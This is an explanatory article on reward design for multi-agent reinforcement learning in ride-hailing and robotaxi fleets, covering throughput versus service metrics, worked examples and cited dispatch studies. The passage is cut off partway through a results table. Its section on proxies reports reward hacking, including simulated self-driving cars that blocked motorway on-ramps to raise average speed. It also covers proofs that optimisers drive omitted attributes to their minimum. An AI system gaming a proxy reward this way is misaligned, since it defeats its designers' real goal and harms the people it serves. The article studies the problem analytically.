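# Reward design for multi-agent reinforcement learning in shared mobility: throughput objectives and service quality

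## How learned controllers run a fleet, and how service is measured

In shared mobility, many people take turns using one fleet of vehicles instead of each keeping a car or bicycle. The best-known form is ride-hailing, in which a rider requests a trip in an app and a company such as Uber, Lyft or China's DiDi finds a driver. Robotaxi companies offer the same service with driverless cars, and researchers call a centrally controlled fleet of such cars autonomous mobility-on-demand (AMoD). Bike-sharing schemes don't have to arrange pickups, but their bikes also collect in places where few people want them.

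The fleets can be large. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has roughly 4,000 cars in total, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from regulators' data that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

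In a fleet that size, software has to decide which car goes to which rider and where empty cars should wait. Engineers can write the rules by hand, or they can have a program learn them by trial and error, using a number that scores each decision. The second approach is called reinforcement learning, and the rules it learns depend heavily on what the score measures.

### One request and one idle car

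*Reinforcement Learning for Ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022) describes the stages of a ride. A rider opens the app, sees a price and accepts it. The platform then looks for a vehicle, and if none is free nearby, the rider has to wait and may give up. The matching wait is the time from the request to the assignment of a vehicle. The pickup wait follows and lasts until the car arrives, and the rider can cancel during this time too. After the ride, the rider pays the fare and the car is free again.

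A match can fail in more ways with human drivers than with robotaxis, which cannot ignore a request. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a dispatching system at DiDi, describes how the platform sends a proposed trip to a driver, who answers or ignores it. After an answer, either side may still cancel.

Dispatch ends the wait for a match. Platforms often collect open requests and free vehicles for a short time and then match the whole batch at once, so that giving one rider a car does not needlessly leave another worse off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that DiDi's software does this every two seconds. Qin and colleagues point out that a longer window keeps riders waiting for a match but lets more cars come free, so the assigned car may be closer. Similarly, a wider search radius makes a match more likely but lengthens the drive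 to the rider. A platform can therefore shift waiting time between the periods before and after the match by adjusting these two settings, even without learning.

Repositioning means deciding where a car should go, or whether it should stay put, after a drop-off. If the car is empty in a suburb at 10:40, it can stay there, drive back towards the theatres, or try the station. The platform reviews its idle vehicles at fixed intervals, much longer than those for matching, and sends some to places where it expects requests. Human drivers can usually refuse, so platforms often pay them to go.

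Qin and colleagues give a small example of why these moves need coordination. Two empty cars are in the same part of town, and one request is about to appear in each of two areas. If each car makes its own best move, both drive to the same area, where one finds no rider, and the request in the other area goes unserved. Sending the cars to different areas would serve both requests.

### State, action, reward and policy

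In reinforcement learning, the car in the suburb is an agent, or decision-maker. Its state is the information the controller has when it makes a decision, such as where the car is, what time it is, and perhaps how many requests and free cars are nearby. An action is something the car can do, such as taking a particular request or driving to the next district. The agent receives a reward, which is a single number, after each step. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time. The engineers must therefore express what they want from the fleet through the reward or through limits they impose from outside.

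"Over time" needs a definition, because a fare now and a fare in two hours are not worth the same to the controller. The usual total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the present step, r₁ that of the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a low value makes the controller short-sighted.

In an example with invented figures, a car can take one of two equally long trips. One pays $20 and ends in a quiet suburb, where the car can expect to earn another $30 that evening. The other pays $14 and ends beside a railway station, where it can expect another $50. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the present fare counts, and the car takes the $20 trip. If γ is 0.9, the suburban trip is worth 20 + 0.9 × 30 = $47 and the station trip 14 + 0.9 × 50 = $59, so the car goes to the station. The choice switches at γ = 0.3. When the car chooses the station,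 the rider going to the suburb depends on another car being available. This preference follows from the fares and the discount, even though no engineer wrote a rule against suburban trips.

The $30 and the $50 are what the literature calls values. The value V(s) of a state s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on, and a program can learn it from trip records. After each trip from s to s′ with fare r, it applies the update

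V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracketed term is the gap between what the trip turned out to be worth and the old estimate. The program moves the estimate by a fraction α of that gap, and after enough trips the values in the table settle and show roughly which places are good or bad to be in.

DiDi has run a dispatcher of this kind in a live market. In Rawat's account, V(s) is a driver's expected discounted income from location s to the end of the day, and for every possible pairing of a driver with a request the software computes a score:

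p × [w₁ · fare + w₂ · (γV(s′) − V(s)) − w₃ · pickup penalty]

Here p is the probability that the trip will take place, and the w's are weights on three terms that the software first puts on a common scale. The middle term is the value of the place where the trip ends minus the value of the place the driver leaves. Reinforcement learning supplies only this term, which concerns income. A standard matching algorithm then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. The rider's wait affects the score through the pickup penalty, and indirectly through p, because riders who face a long wait cancel more often.

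Other designs include the rider's experience in the reward. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026), an open simulator for fleets whose passengers share vehicles, provides a default reward that starts with revenue, calculated as a fixed sum per order plus an amount that grows with distance and number of passengers. It subtracts a penalty for each new passenger's expected travel time and another for any delay to passengers already on board. The delay penalty is typically heavier, on the grounds that passengers mind a trip that keeps getting longer more than one that was long from the start. Users can change all of these weights.

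### Why a fleet becomes many agents

A single agent could in principle control the whole fleet, but it would have too many possible actions. Researchers commonly divide the city into hexagonal cells, and an idle car can then stay where it is or drive to one of six neighbouring cells, which makes seven choices. Ten idle cars have 7¹⁰ joint choices, about 282 million. For 4,000 idle cars the number of joint choices has 3,381 digits, so no program can learn a separate value for each.

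Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) splits the decision among agents, each choosing from its own short list of actions. The difficulty is then that each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. For example, a good corner to wait at becomes a bad one once thirty other cars have learned to wait there.

The agent is most often a vehicle or its driver. Zhao and colleagues make each vehicle an agent but stress that all of them serve the platform's objective, so the fleet's reward is the sum of the vehicles' rewards. A human driver who keeps the fare, by contrast, has their own objective. Many systems train one policy on the pooled trips of all drivers, then apply it to each driver.

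The review by Qin and colleagues describes less obvious choices of agent. In one system, each agent is a map cell, and a manager agent sets goals for each group of cells. In another, each trip request is an agent that decides whether to accept a match now or wait for the next batch. Even a single platform-wide agent is workable if its actions are coarse enough, such as setting the number of cars to send from each zone to each other zone, because the list of possible actions then no longer grows with the fleet.

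Designers also choose what information is available during training and during operation. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides the field into methods that are centralised throughout, methods that are decentralised throughout, and methods that combine centralised training with decentralised execution, which are the most common. During training, a component called the critic can use the state of the whole system and every agent's action to estimate how good the joint action was. After training, engineers discard or ignore the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The critic helps because a car that finds no rider may have chosen a bad location, or it may have chosen a good one that five other cars also chose, and a critic with information on all six cars can distinguish these cases.

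A "decentralised" commercial fleet is more centralised than the word suggests. The company's servers track every car's location, and in the simulator of Zhao and colleagues every agent has full information. Two cars must also be kept from setting off for the same rider. In practice this is often done by a central matching step, like the one at DiDi, which takes the learned values as input.

### What the numbers measure

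Throughput is how much the fleet handles. Papers and companies measure it in several ways:

- Trips served: the number of trips the fleet completes in an hour or a day.
- Gross merchandise volume (GMV): the total fares of completed trips.
- Profit: fares minus the cost of earning them, such as drivers' pay, charging and empty driving.
- Driver income: on many platforms roughly proportional to fares, so that it tends to move with GMV.

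Service quality is what riders experience:

- Matching wait: the time from the request to the assignment of a vehicle.
- Pickup wait: the time from the assignment to the vehicle's arrival.
- Response rate: the share of requests to which the platform assigns a vehicle.
- Completion rate: the share of requests that end in a finished trip.
- Detour time: in a shared vehicle, the extra travel time compared with a direct ride.
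- Coverage: how evenly service reaches the districts of a city, for example the share of each district's travellers who get a ride.

Price belongs with these wherever the controller also sets fares.

Papers do not name or measure waiting times consistently. *One Step is Enough* (2025), a paper on dispatch for shared rides, reports the wait for a match and the wait for pickup separately, and calls the first "confirmation time". In Zhao and colleagues' simulator, "wait time" runs from the request to the car's arrival, so it includes both. Liu and colleagues report an average pickup time measured from assignment. A dispatcher that held requests for a minute to find closer cars could lower this average while making riders wait longer overall.

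Completion rate is the most ambiguous measure because it has two definitions, and the resulting rates can move in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues divide completed trips by all requests, as do Qin and colleagues, who call the result the fulfilment rate. Liu and colleagues divide by assigned orders only. If a platform receives 100 requests, assigns 80 and completes 72, its completion rate is 72% by the first definition and 90% by the second. If it instead assigns only the 40 easiest requests and completes 38, the first rate falls to 38% and the second rises to 95%. Any completion rate therefore needs to be reported with its denominator.

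If the number of requests is fixed, trips served equals that number times the completion rate over all requests, so a controller that maximises trips also maximises this rate. Throughput can still conflict with other aspects of service, since riders may wait longer for the same number of trips, or the trips may go to some districts and not to others. A reward that counts fares can also rise while the number of trips falls, if the trips get longer.

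### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer optimises in place of the outcome they want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define both terms more precisely, relative to a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true objective in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy.

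Among ordinary drivers, high average speed goes together with short journey times. But in one road-traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never got onto it.

An older definition by Skalse and colleagues, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), is broader. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy scores any policy higher than one that is actually better. Nearly every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so it does little to separate harmful rewards from harmless ones. The comparison with a base policy is more useful for a fleet, and an obvious base policy is to send the nearest free car.

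Whether throughput is a proxy depends on whose goal it serves. A city that licenses robotaxis to help people get around may accept trips per day as a proxy for good service, and that proxy can fail. When a company wants profit and rewards profit, any harm to riders comes from a conflict of interest, not reward hacking. Riders may be poorly served in either case, but the remedies differ.

A company could reply that riders who have bad experiences leave, so poor service eventually lowers throughput too. Qin and colleagues make this point, and also note that the feedback takes a long time to arrive. Training episodes commonly last a single simulated day, so they don't include the loss of a rider who deletes the app a month later. We therefore need evidence about particular rewards to determine when a controller that maximises a throughput measure gives riders worse service than the same fleet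 would give under a different reward or a simple rule.

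## What rewards for trips and revenue leave out

A throughput reward pays the controller each time a trip takes place. The common versions differ in how much they pay:

- Trip reward: r = 1 for every completed trip, whatever its length.
- Revenue reward: r = the fare.
- Profit reward: r = the fare minus the cost of earning it, including the empty drive to the rider.

Some designs reward both trips and revenue. *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem* (Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto, 2023) uses the reward r = ride time + b, where ride time stands in for the fare and b is a constant paid for every trip. Raising b shifts the preference from long trips toward short ones, because a car making short trips can collect the constant more often in an hour.

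None of these formulas includes the rider's wait or address. Both still affect the total reward, because time a car spends on one trip is unavailable for another. If each trip earns a reward r and occupies a car for T minutes, from assignment to drop-off, a car that always has another rider waiting earns 60r/T an hour. When there are too few cars for everyone, and ignoring where each trip ends, a controller therefore earns the most by ranking requests by r/T, the reward per minute of vehicle time.

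### Twelve cars and two districts

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect of this ranking can be. Twelve cars serve a city centre and a suburb. In the centre, 60 people an hour request a ride. Each trip takes 12 minutes, including a 3-minute pickup, and pays $8. In the suburb, 12 people an hour request a ride. Each trip takes 30 minutes, including a 10-minute pickup, and pays $22. For simplicity, requests arrive at a steady rate, each car stays in one district, and pickup times don't depend on how many cars are nearby.

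Each hour, a car in the centre completes five trips and collects $40, while a car in the suburb completes two and collects $44. Serving everyone would take twelve cars in the centre and six in the suburb, six more than the fleet has.

Under a trip reward, all twelve cars go to the centre. Under a revenue reward, cars go to the suburb for the extra $4 an hour until six of them serve everyone there, and the other six serve half of the centre. A planner who wanted to serve the same share of each district would send four cars to the suburb.

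| | Trip reward: none in the suburb | Revenue reward: six in the suburb | Equal shares: four in the suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | 60 | 42 | 48 |
| Revenue per hour | $480 | $504 | $496 |
| Central requests served | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Suburban requests served | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Average pickup wait of served riders | 3.0 min | 5.0 min | 4.2 min |

Equal shares cost the company $8 an hour, or 1.6% of the highest possible revenue, and give six more trips than the revenue reward does, but neither reward produces them. With n cars in the suburb, up to six, the fleet completes 60 − 3n trips and earns 480 + 4n dollars. Both totals change linearly with n, so trips are highest with no cars in the suburb and revenue is highest with six.

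Mixing the two rewards doesn't help. If the controller receives the fare plus a bonus of b dollars per trip, its total is

480 + 60b + (4 − 3b)n

The controller sends six cars to the suburb when b is below $1.33 and none when b is above it. At exactly $1.33, every split scores the same, so no bonus makes the equal split the only best choice. In a real city, the score doesn't change linearly with the split, because pickups get longer as the last idle cars leave a district. An intermediate split can then score highest, but a small change in a fare or bonus may still move a large part of a district's service.

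A reward for profit can reverse the choice again. Suppose cars average 20 km/h in the centre and 40 km/h in the suburb, and each kilometre costs 30 cents. A central car then makes a profit of $34 an hour and a suburban car $32. A profit reward would send all twelve cars to the centre, although the fares have not changed.

The average wait is misleading here because it is lowest when the suburb gets no service at all. A rider whom no car picks up has no pickup wait and drops out of the average. Even if every unserved rider is counted as a 15-minute wait, abandoning the suburb still looks best, because the average is 5.0 minutes under the trip reward, 9.2 under the revenue reward and 7.8 with equal shares. The twelve suburban riders have too little effect on an average that also includes sixty central ones, so only separate figures for each district show what happened to them.

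### When shorter pickups raise throughput

Better service for riders sometimes also increases throughput. If the central pickup time in the example falls from three minutes to two, each trip occupies a car for 11 minutes, and eleven cars can serve all 60 central requests. The twelfth car can then complete two trips in the suburb, which raises the fleet's total from 60 trips to 62. A reward that counts only trips therefore also encourages shorter pickups in this case.

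The conflict also disappears when there are enough cars. With eighteen cars, the fleet can serve all 72 requests, and the trip, revenue and profit rewards lead to the same allocation.

Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto's experiment fits both points. They spread the reward for a trip over the time from assignment to drop-off and discount the later portions, so a long pickup makes the trip worth less even though the reward has no separate term for waiting. If a step lasts one minute, their discount factor of 0.9 makes a ten-minute ride with b = 0 worth 5.7 after a three-minute pickup and 4.4 after a ten-minute one.

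Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto trained the controller on Uber and Lyft trips in Brooklyn from January 2022 and tested it on trips from February, with 100,000 requests a day. The average time from a request to the car's arrival was about 50% lower with 500 cars, and 46% lower with 1,000, than under a rule that sends the nearest car. Cancellations fell by about 13% and 9%, respectively, and the cars spent more time carrying passengers, so the controller did not shorten the average just by dropping more riders. With 2,000 cars, the controller and the nearest-car rule did about equally well. With 3,000, all the methods they tried performed alike, including random assignment.

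A controller gains most from cutting wasted driving when cars are scarce, which is also when better service in one district means worse service in another.

### Dearest trip first or shortest trip first

*Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of dispatch methods on real demand. Its simulator used three weeks of DiDi orders and had about 7,000 drivers on a map of hexagonal cells. Two of the methods were hand-written rules, one giving drivers the shortest trips first and the other the most expensive. Two more were trained controllers that treated every driver as an agent. In one, each driver learned independently. In the other, training also took into account the average behaviour of nearby drivers. The table gives the changes relative to random assignment, with the response rate covering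 all requests.

| Dispatcher | Revenue (GMV) | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trip first | −4.60% | +3.15% |
| Most expensive trip first | +4.78% | −6.21% |
| Learned, independent drivers | +6.27% | +4.67% |
| Learned, with neighbours' behaviour | +7.78% | +5.35% |

One of the two hand-written rules gained trips and lost revenue, and the other did the reverse, as in the twelve-car example. The learned controllers gained on both measures. This is possible because both hand-written rules waste vehicle time by ignoring where a trip ends, and a controller that avoids this waste can use the time to increase both trips and revenue. A controller must trade one for the other only once the waste is gone, and the experiment doesn't show how close the learned controllers came to that point.

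A revenue reward alone does not explain these gains. Li and colleagues added a destination term to each driver's fare, equal to the number of requests there minus the number of drivers, which also promotes cooperation. To test this term, they trained independent drivers on a tenth of the orders with four different rewards. Rewarding drivers with only their own fares raised revenue by 0.36% and the response rate by 0.30% over random assignment. With the destination term, the gains were 2.97% and 2.54%. Rewarding them with the average income of all drivers did slightly worse than random assignment, with or without the term.

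The destination term makes it harder for some riders to get a car. Li and colleagues explain that their controllers are less likely to choose an expensive trip to a suburb with little demand. The city's response rate rises because the driver stays where other people need rides. Li and colleagues report that rate only for the whole city, so the size of the effect on riders going to the suburb is unknown.

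This simulator also ignored pickup distances. A second simulator used exact locations and 9,000 drivers, and its riders were more likely to cancel when the car took longer to arrive. Li and colleagues used it to compare their controllers with a central matching method that minimises pickup distance. The better controller earned 0.06% more than the central method after cancellations, but its average pickup time was 5.49% longer. The independent version earned 0.48% less, and its pickups took 5.90% longer. Pickups were longer with both controllers even though their rewards included a small penalty for pickup distance.

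Li and colleagues call the longer pickup times tolerable because the revenue figures are orders of magnitude larger than the pickup times. This argument is weak because it compares money with minutes, so the result depends on the units. Riders waited over 5% longer, while revenue rose by close to 0%.

### Pickup distance, income and completed trips at DiDi

In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a DiDi dispatcher separately for riders and for drivers. The reward for riders was the negative of the total pickup distance, and the reward for drivers was the total price of the orders served. They tested the distance reward in quiet periods, with at most 1.1 requests per driver, and the price reward in busy ones, with up to four. The results therefore can't show how the service and revenue rewards would compare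 at the same level of demand.

Shorter pickups need not mean more trips. In the quiet periods with the largest fleets, a standard matching algorithm completed 83% of all requests. A competing method, which learns when to match a batch, cut the average pickup distance by 12% but completed only 80%. The dispatcher of Yue and colleagues achieved almost the same cut and completed 85%. The competing method probably completed fewer requests because it held them for closer cars and some riders gave up waiting.

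The distance reward also gives a dispatcher no incentive to serve anyone. Each served order can only lower the total, so a dispatcher that served nobody would score zero, the highest possible value. The completion rates show that training did not produce such a dispatcher.

In the busiest periods, with two to four requests per driver, every method completed between 39% and 46% of requests. Which riders a method served mattered more than how many. In the smallest fleets, the dispatcher trained on prices earned 3.9% more than a greedy method that picks the best available pair first, though both completed 41% of requests. Rounding could hide a difference of at most about 2.5% in trips completed, so at least part of the extra income must have come from more expensive trips.

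The best evidence that throughput and service can improve together comes from live trials of GenMatch, a dispatcher developed by Liu and colleagues. They trained it to reproduce past matches that had ended in completed trips, rather than to maximise a reward. They tested it in five cities in DiDi's markets outside China, two only in simulation, two only in live trials, and one in both. The live trials lasted 14 days and alternated hourly between GenMatch and DiDi's existing system.

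With GenMatch, the completion rate rose by an average of 3.86%, GMV rose by 2.97% and the average pickup time fell by 1.84%. The number of completed trips also rose, by 3.84%, while the platform sent drivers slightly fewer offers. GenMatch therefore did not raise the completion rate, which covers only assigned orders, just by avoiding difficult ones. Riders also cancelled less often before a driver answered. GMV grew less than the number of trips, which suggests that the average fare fell by a little under 1%.

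Liu and colleagues also tested a partial version that kept DiDi's existing formula for valuing matches and replaced only the predictions of whether drivers would answer and whether either side would cancel. It shortened pickups by 4.85%, far more than full GenMatch did, but raised completions by only 1.93% and GMV by only 1.49%. The system with the shortest pickups may therefore not complete the most trips, even when all three measures improve.

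The gains were smaller in the simulators, where completions rose by 0.23% to 1.17%, GMV rose by 0.11% to 0.55%, and pickups were 0.23% to 0.72% shorter. Liu and colleagues also ran Yue and colleagues' dispatcher in these simulators. Its pickups were slightly shorter than the existing system's, but its GMV was 0.05% to 0.47% lower. In the live trials, GenMatch's advantage was greatest at peak times, when completions rose by 4.12%, compared with 3.24% in quiet periods. This agrees with the Brooklyn result that better dispatch matters more when cars are scarce.

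### What happens to attributes outside the reward

These experiments measured service across a whole city or zone. They do not show what happens to something the reward omits, such as service to a particular suburb. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this question in general terms in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, and a person's true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine makes the proxy as large as it can.

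Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the earlier state could not have been final.

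This may do little harm, since the omitted attributes may matter little. A stronger theorem gives two conditions under which true utility falls below any chosen level. The first is compactness, which means that the feasible states at least as good as a given level form a closed and bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. True utility rises at first and later falls below its starting point.

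In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that a lower limit on the omitted attributes can limit the harm. In one example, true utility is x + y, neither x nor y can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximises x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at x = y = 2. Neth also points out that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even when utility has such a limit.

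Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how well the paper's results apply to real settings. How well they apply to a fleet depends on what the reward omits.

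The model assumes that more of any attribute always uses up resources, but in the twelve-car example a shorter central pickup freed a car. Promptness and trips rose together, so rewarding only trips does not push a controller to minimize promptness. The assumption becomes realistic only when shortening pickups further would require cars to stand idle near possible riders.

Suburban service fits the model better. One suburban trip takes as much vehicle time as two and a half central ones, so the two compete when cars are scarce. A reward that counted only central trips would leave the suburb with no service, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary trip reward has the same effect even though it counts suburban trips, because those trips take longer. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit a feature from proxies that include the right features but weight them wrongly, and the theorem covers only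 omission.

Trip and revenue rewards do omit evenness between districts, defined here as the share of requests served in the worse-served district. Evenness falls to zero under the trip reward but only to one half under the revenue reward, because by then every suburban rider has a car. Moving another car out of the centre would lower evenness further without adding revenue, so the exchange on which the proof depends no longer works. The model assumes unlimited demand, whereas a real fleet faces limited demand. With eighteen cars, the exchange never increases the reward, and evenness stays at 100%.

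The prediction of unlimited harm doesn't apply here either, because service cannot fall below zero and a rider who waits too long will leave. Actual Balance is the more useful test. Whether it holds depends on the city's priorities, and no simulation can settle what those should be. Suppose the fleet now serves two thirds of each district. If the city believes no number of extra central trips can make up for a suburb without service, the condition holds, and a controller that fully maximises trips will make things worse. If the city only wants to move as many people as possible, 60 trips are better than 48 and the condition fails.

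The theorem also describes only the end result of optimization, which a weak controller may never come near. Li and colleagues' drivers, for example, barely beat random assignment when trained only on their own fares. As training methods improve, fleets will get closer to whatever extreme their reward implies, and an omission from the reward that did little harm before may begin to matter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to require the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the example, the company could keep four cars' worth of suburban service and improve dispatch within that limit. The second is for people to revise the proxy at intervals so that it counts the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good.

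Neth replies that these remedies require measuring the omitted attributes, which designers usually leave out because they are hard to measure. This objection is weaker for a fleet, since the platform can log where each request came from and whether a car arrived. But people who have stopped opening the app don't appear in those records.

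## How the weights on two kinds of waiting change behaviour

Trip and revenue rewards leave out the rider's wait, but a designer can put it in. The simplest way is to subtract both kinds of waiting:

r = −(a × matching wait + b × pickup wait)

If the reward contains nothing else, only the ratio of the two weights matters. In papers, a ratio of 4:1 means that one second of matching wait is penalised as much as four seconds of pickup wait. The designer has to choose this ratio, and a bad choice can make riders wait longer than they would under a simple rule.

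### Matching now or holding the request

Suppose a rider requests a trip when the nearest free car is six minutes away. If the platform assigns that car at once, the rider waits six minutes. If it holds the request for 20 seconds and another car drops off a passenger two minutes away, the rider waits two minutes and 20 seconds, and the first car stays free for someone closer. If no closer car becomes free, the rider waits six minutes and 20 seconds.

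Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A timely match for ride-hailing and ride-pooling services*, measured this trade-off in a simulator based on Manhattan trip records from early 2022. They compared immediate matching with matching at fixed intervals, using the same algorithm to pair riders with cars in every case. The first four columns of the table give their results in seconds. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows the weights for which each interval is the best of the five.

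| Interval | Matching wait | Pickup wait | Total | Best if a second of matching wait counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (at once) | 1.7 | 300.7 | 302.4 | more than 4.7 seconds of pickup |
| 5 s | 6.8 | 276.8 | 283.6 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| 15 s | 16.7 | 252.0 | 268.7 | 0.44 to 2.5 |
| 30 s | 31.1 | 245.6 | 276.7 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| 60 s | 62.5 | 235.4 | 298.0 | less than 0.32 |

The first few seconds of holding requests save the most pickup wait. Going from instant matching to five-second batches adds 5.1 seconds of matching wait and cuts pickup wait by 23.9 seconds. Going from 30 to 60 seconds adds 31.4 seconds of matching wait and cuts pickup wait by only 10.2. With equal weights on the two waits, the best interval is 15 seconds. If matching wait has four times the weight of pickup wait, the best interval falls to five seconds, and at eight times the platform should match at once. If pickup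 wait has four times the weight of matching wait, the platform should hold requests for 60 seconds.

Bao and colleagues trained a controller to vary the interval by deciding every second whether to match or wait. It beat the 15-second rule on both measures, with a matching wait of 15.3 seconds and a pickup wait of 247.2 seconds. It usually matched every 10 to 20 seconds, holding requests longer when many riders were waiting and matching sooner when few drivers were free. The gain was larger for shared rides, where holding requests also helps to find two passengers going the same way. Total delay, including detours, fell by about a fifth compared with the best fixed interval.

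These runs probably understate the harm of instant matching. Each lasted only ten minutes, and the simulator added newly available drivers based on historical rates, so sending a car on a long pickup did not leave fewer cars for later riders, as would happen in a real fleet.

### The wild goose chase

Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, describe how few cars are free when demand is high, so a platform that immediately assigns the nearest free car to every request often sends one from far away. The long drive to the rider keeps that car busy, which leaves even fewer free cars for the next rider. Drivers also earn less because they spend more time driving unpaid, and some go home. Arnott had noticed this possibility in 1996 but treated it as a curiosity.

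The argument rests on counting cars. Each of a fleet's L cars is idle, driving to a rider, or carrying one. If the fleet completes Q trips a minute, with an average pickup time of T minutes and an average ride of t minutes, then

L = I + TQ + tQ

where I is the number of idle cars. Solving for Q gives

Q = (L − I) / (t + T)

When fewer cars are idle, more are busy, which raises the numerator. But the nearest idle car is also further away, which raises T and the denominator.

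An example with invented figures shows both effects. A fleet has 100 cars, rides last 15 minutes, and the pickup time is 12/√I minutes, where I is the number of idle cars. The square root follows from geometry if idle cars are spread evenly over a plane and drive in straight lines.

| Idle cars | Pickup time | Cars driving to riders | Cars carrying riders | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 min | 8 | 56 | 226 |
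| 16 | 3 min | 14 | 70 | 280 |
| 9 | 4 min | 19 | 72 | 287 |
| 4 | 6 min | 27 | 69 | 274 |
| 1 | 12 min | 44 | 55 | 220 |

The fleet completes about as many trips when pickups take 12 minutes as when they take two. In the last row, 44 of its 100 cars are driving to distant riders.

Castillo and colleagues derive from this model a warning sign they call slack, the number of idle cars divided by the number driving to riders. Under the square-root rule, putting 1% of the idle cars to use lengthens every pickup by about 0.5%. When slack is below one half, the longer pickups occupy more additional cars than the platform has just put to use, and the number of trips falls.

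Castillo and colleagues checked the prediction against Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. They estimated that the threshold there was between a quarter and a half. Slack was below one half in 11.4% of half-hour periods and below one quarter in 1.36%. Pickup times and cancellations rose steeply as slack fell towards the threshold. Among periods with similar numbers of drivers, the number of trips began to fall once the expected pickup time passed about five minutes. Heavy traffic could explain part of this pattern, since it lengthens both pickups and rides.

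*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) finds that under nearest-car dispatch, the same market can settle into either a good state with short pickups or a bad one with long pickups. A small change in how a fleet matches riders could therefore greatly change how long they wait.

A platform can avoid long pickups by holding requests until a nearby car comes free, or by setting a maximum pickup distance. Uber had a limit of around twenty minutes' drive at the time, but used it only to prevent extreme cases. Castillo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, report that the company's product leaders would have been very reluctant to make riders wait for a match, because riders like to see a car coming as soon as they order. That preference is a commercial reason to weight the matching wait heavily. Castillo and colleagues prefer higher prices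 at busy times, so that riders pay for the shorter pickups, and the published version of their paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), concludes that this works better than changing the matching algorithm.

A throughput reward can serve riders better than a reward for short waits. A controller trained mainly to minimise the matching wait may assign distant drivers straight away, which can start a wild goose chase, where drivers spend much of their time travelling to faraway pickups. This reduces trips and driver income and lengthens pickup times, so a controller trained to maximise trips over a whole day should learn to avoid it.

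### Eight rewards in San Francisco

In *RAST-MoE-RL*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained dispatchers with different weights on the two kinds of waiting and compared the results. They used the trip records that Uber and Lyft filed with California's regulator for 2019, when San Francisco had about 170,000 completed trips a day. They trained on some periods of the year and tested on others.

Tang and colleagues' controller is a single central network. It receives the time of day and, for every zone of the city, the number of waiting riders, the number of idle drivers and the rates at which both arrive. For each zone, it chooses whether to match now or hold. The main version contains sixteen small sub-networks, called experts, and uses four at a time. The team trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that keeps each policy update small.

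The experiments tested seven fixed ratios and one adaptive reward, in which a penalty grows when more than 5% of requests are late and shrinks otherwise. The table gives the average waits in seconds for the sixteen-expert network.

| Weights (matching:pickup) | Matching wait | Pickup wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 2,236 | 456 | 2,692 |
| 1:4 | 1,387 | 501 | 1,888 |
| 1:1 | 283 | 508 | 791 |
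| 2:1 | 291 | 511 | 802 |
| 3:1 | 278 | 532 | 810 |
| 4:1 | 257 | 536 | 793 |
| 8:1 | 0 | 1,746 | 1,746 |
| Adaptive | 181 | 524 | 705 |

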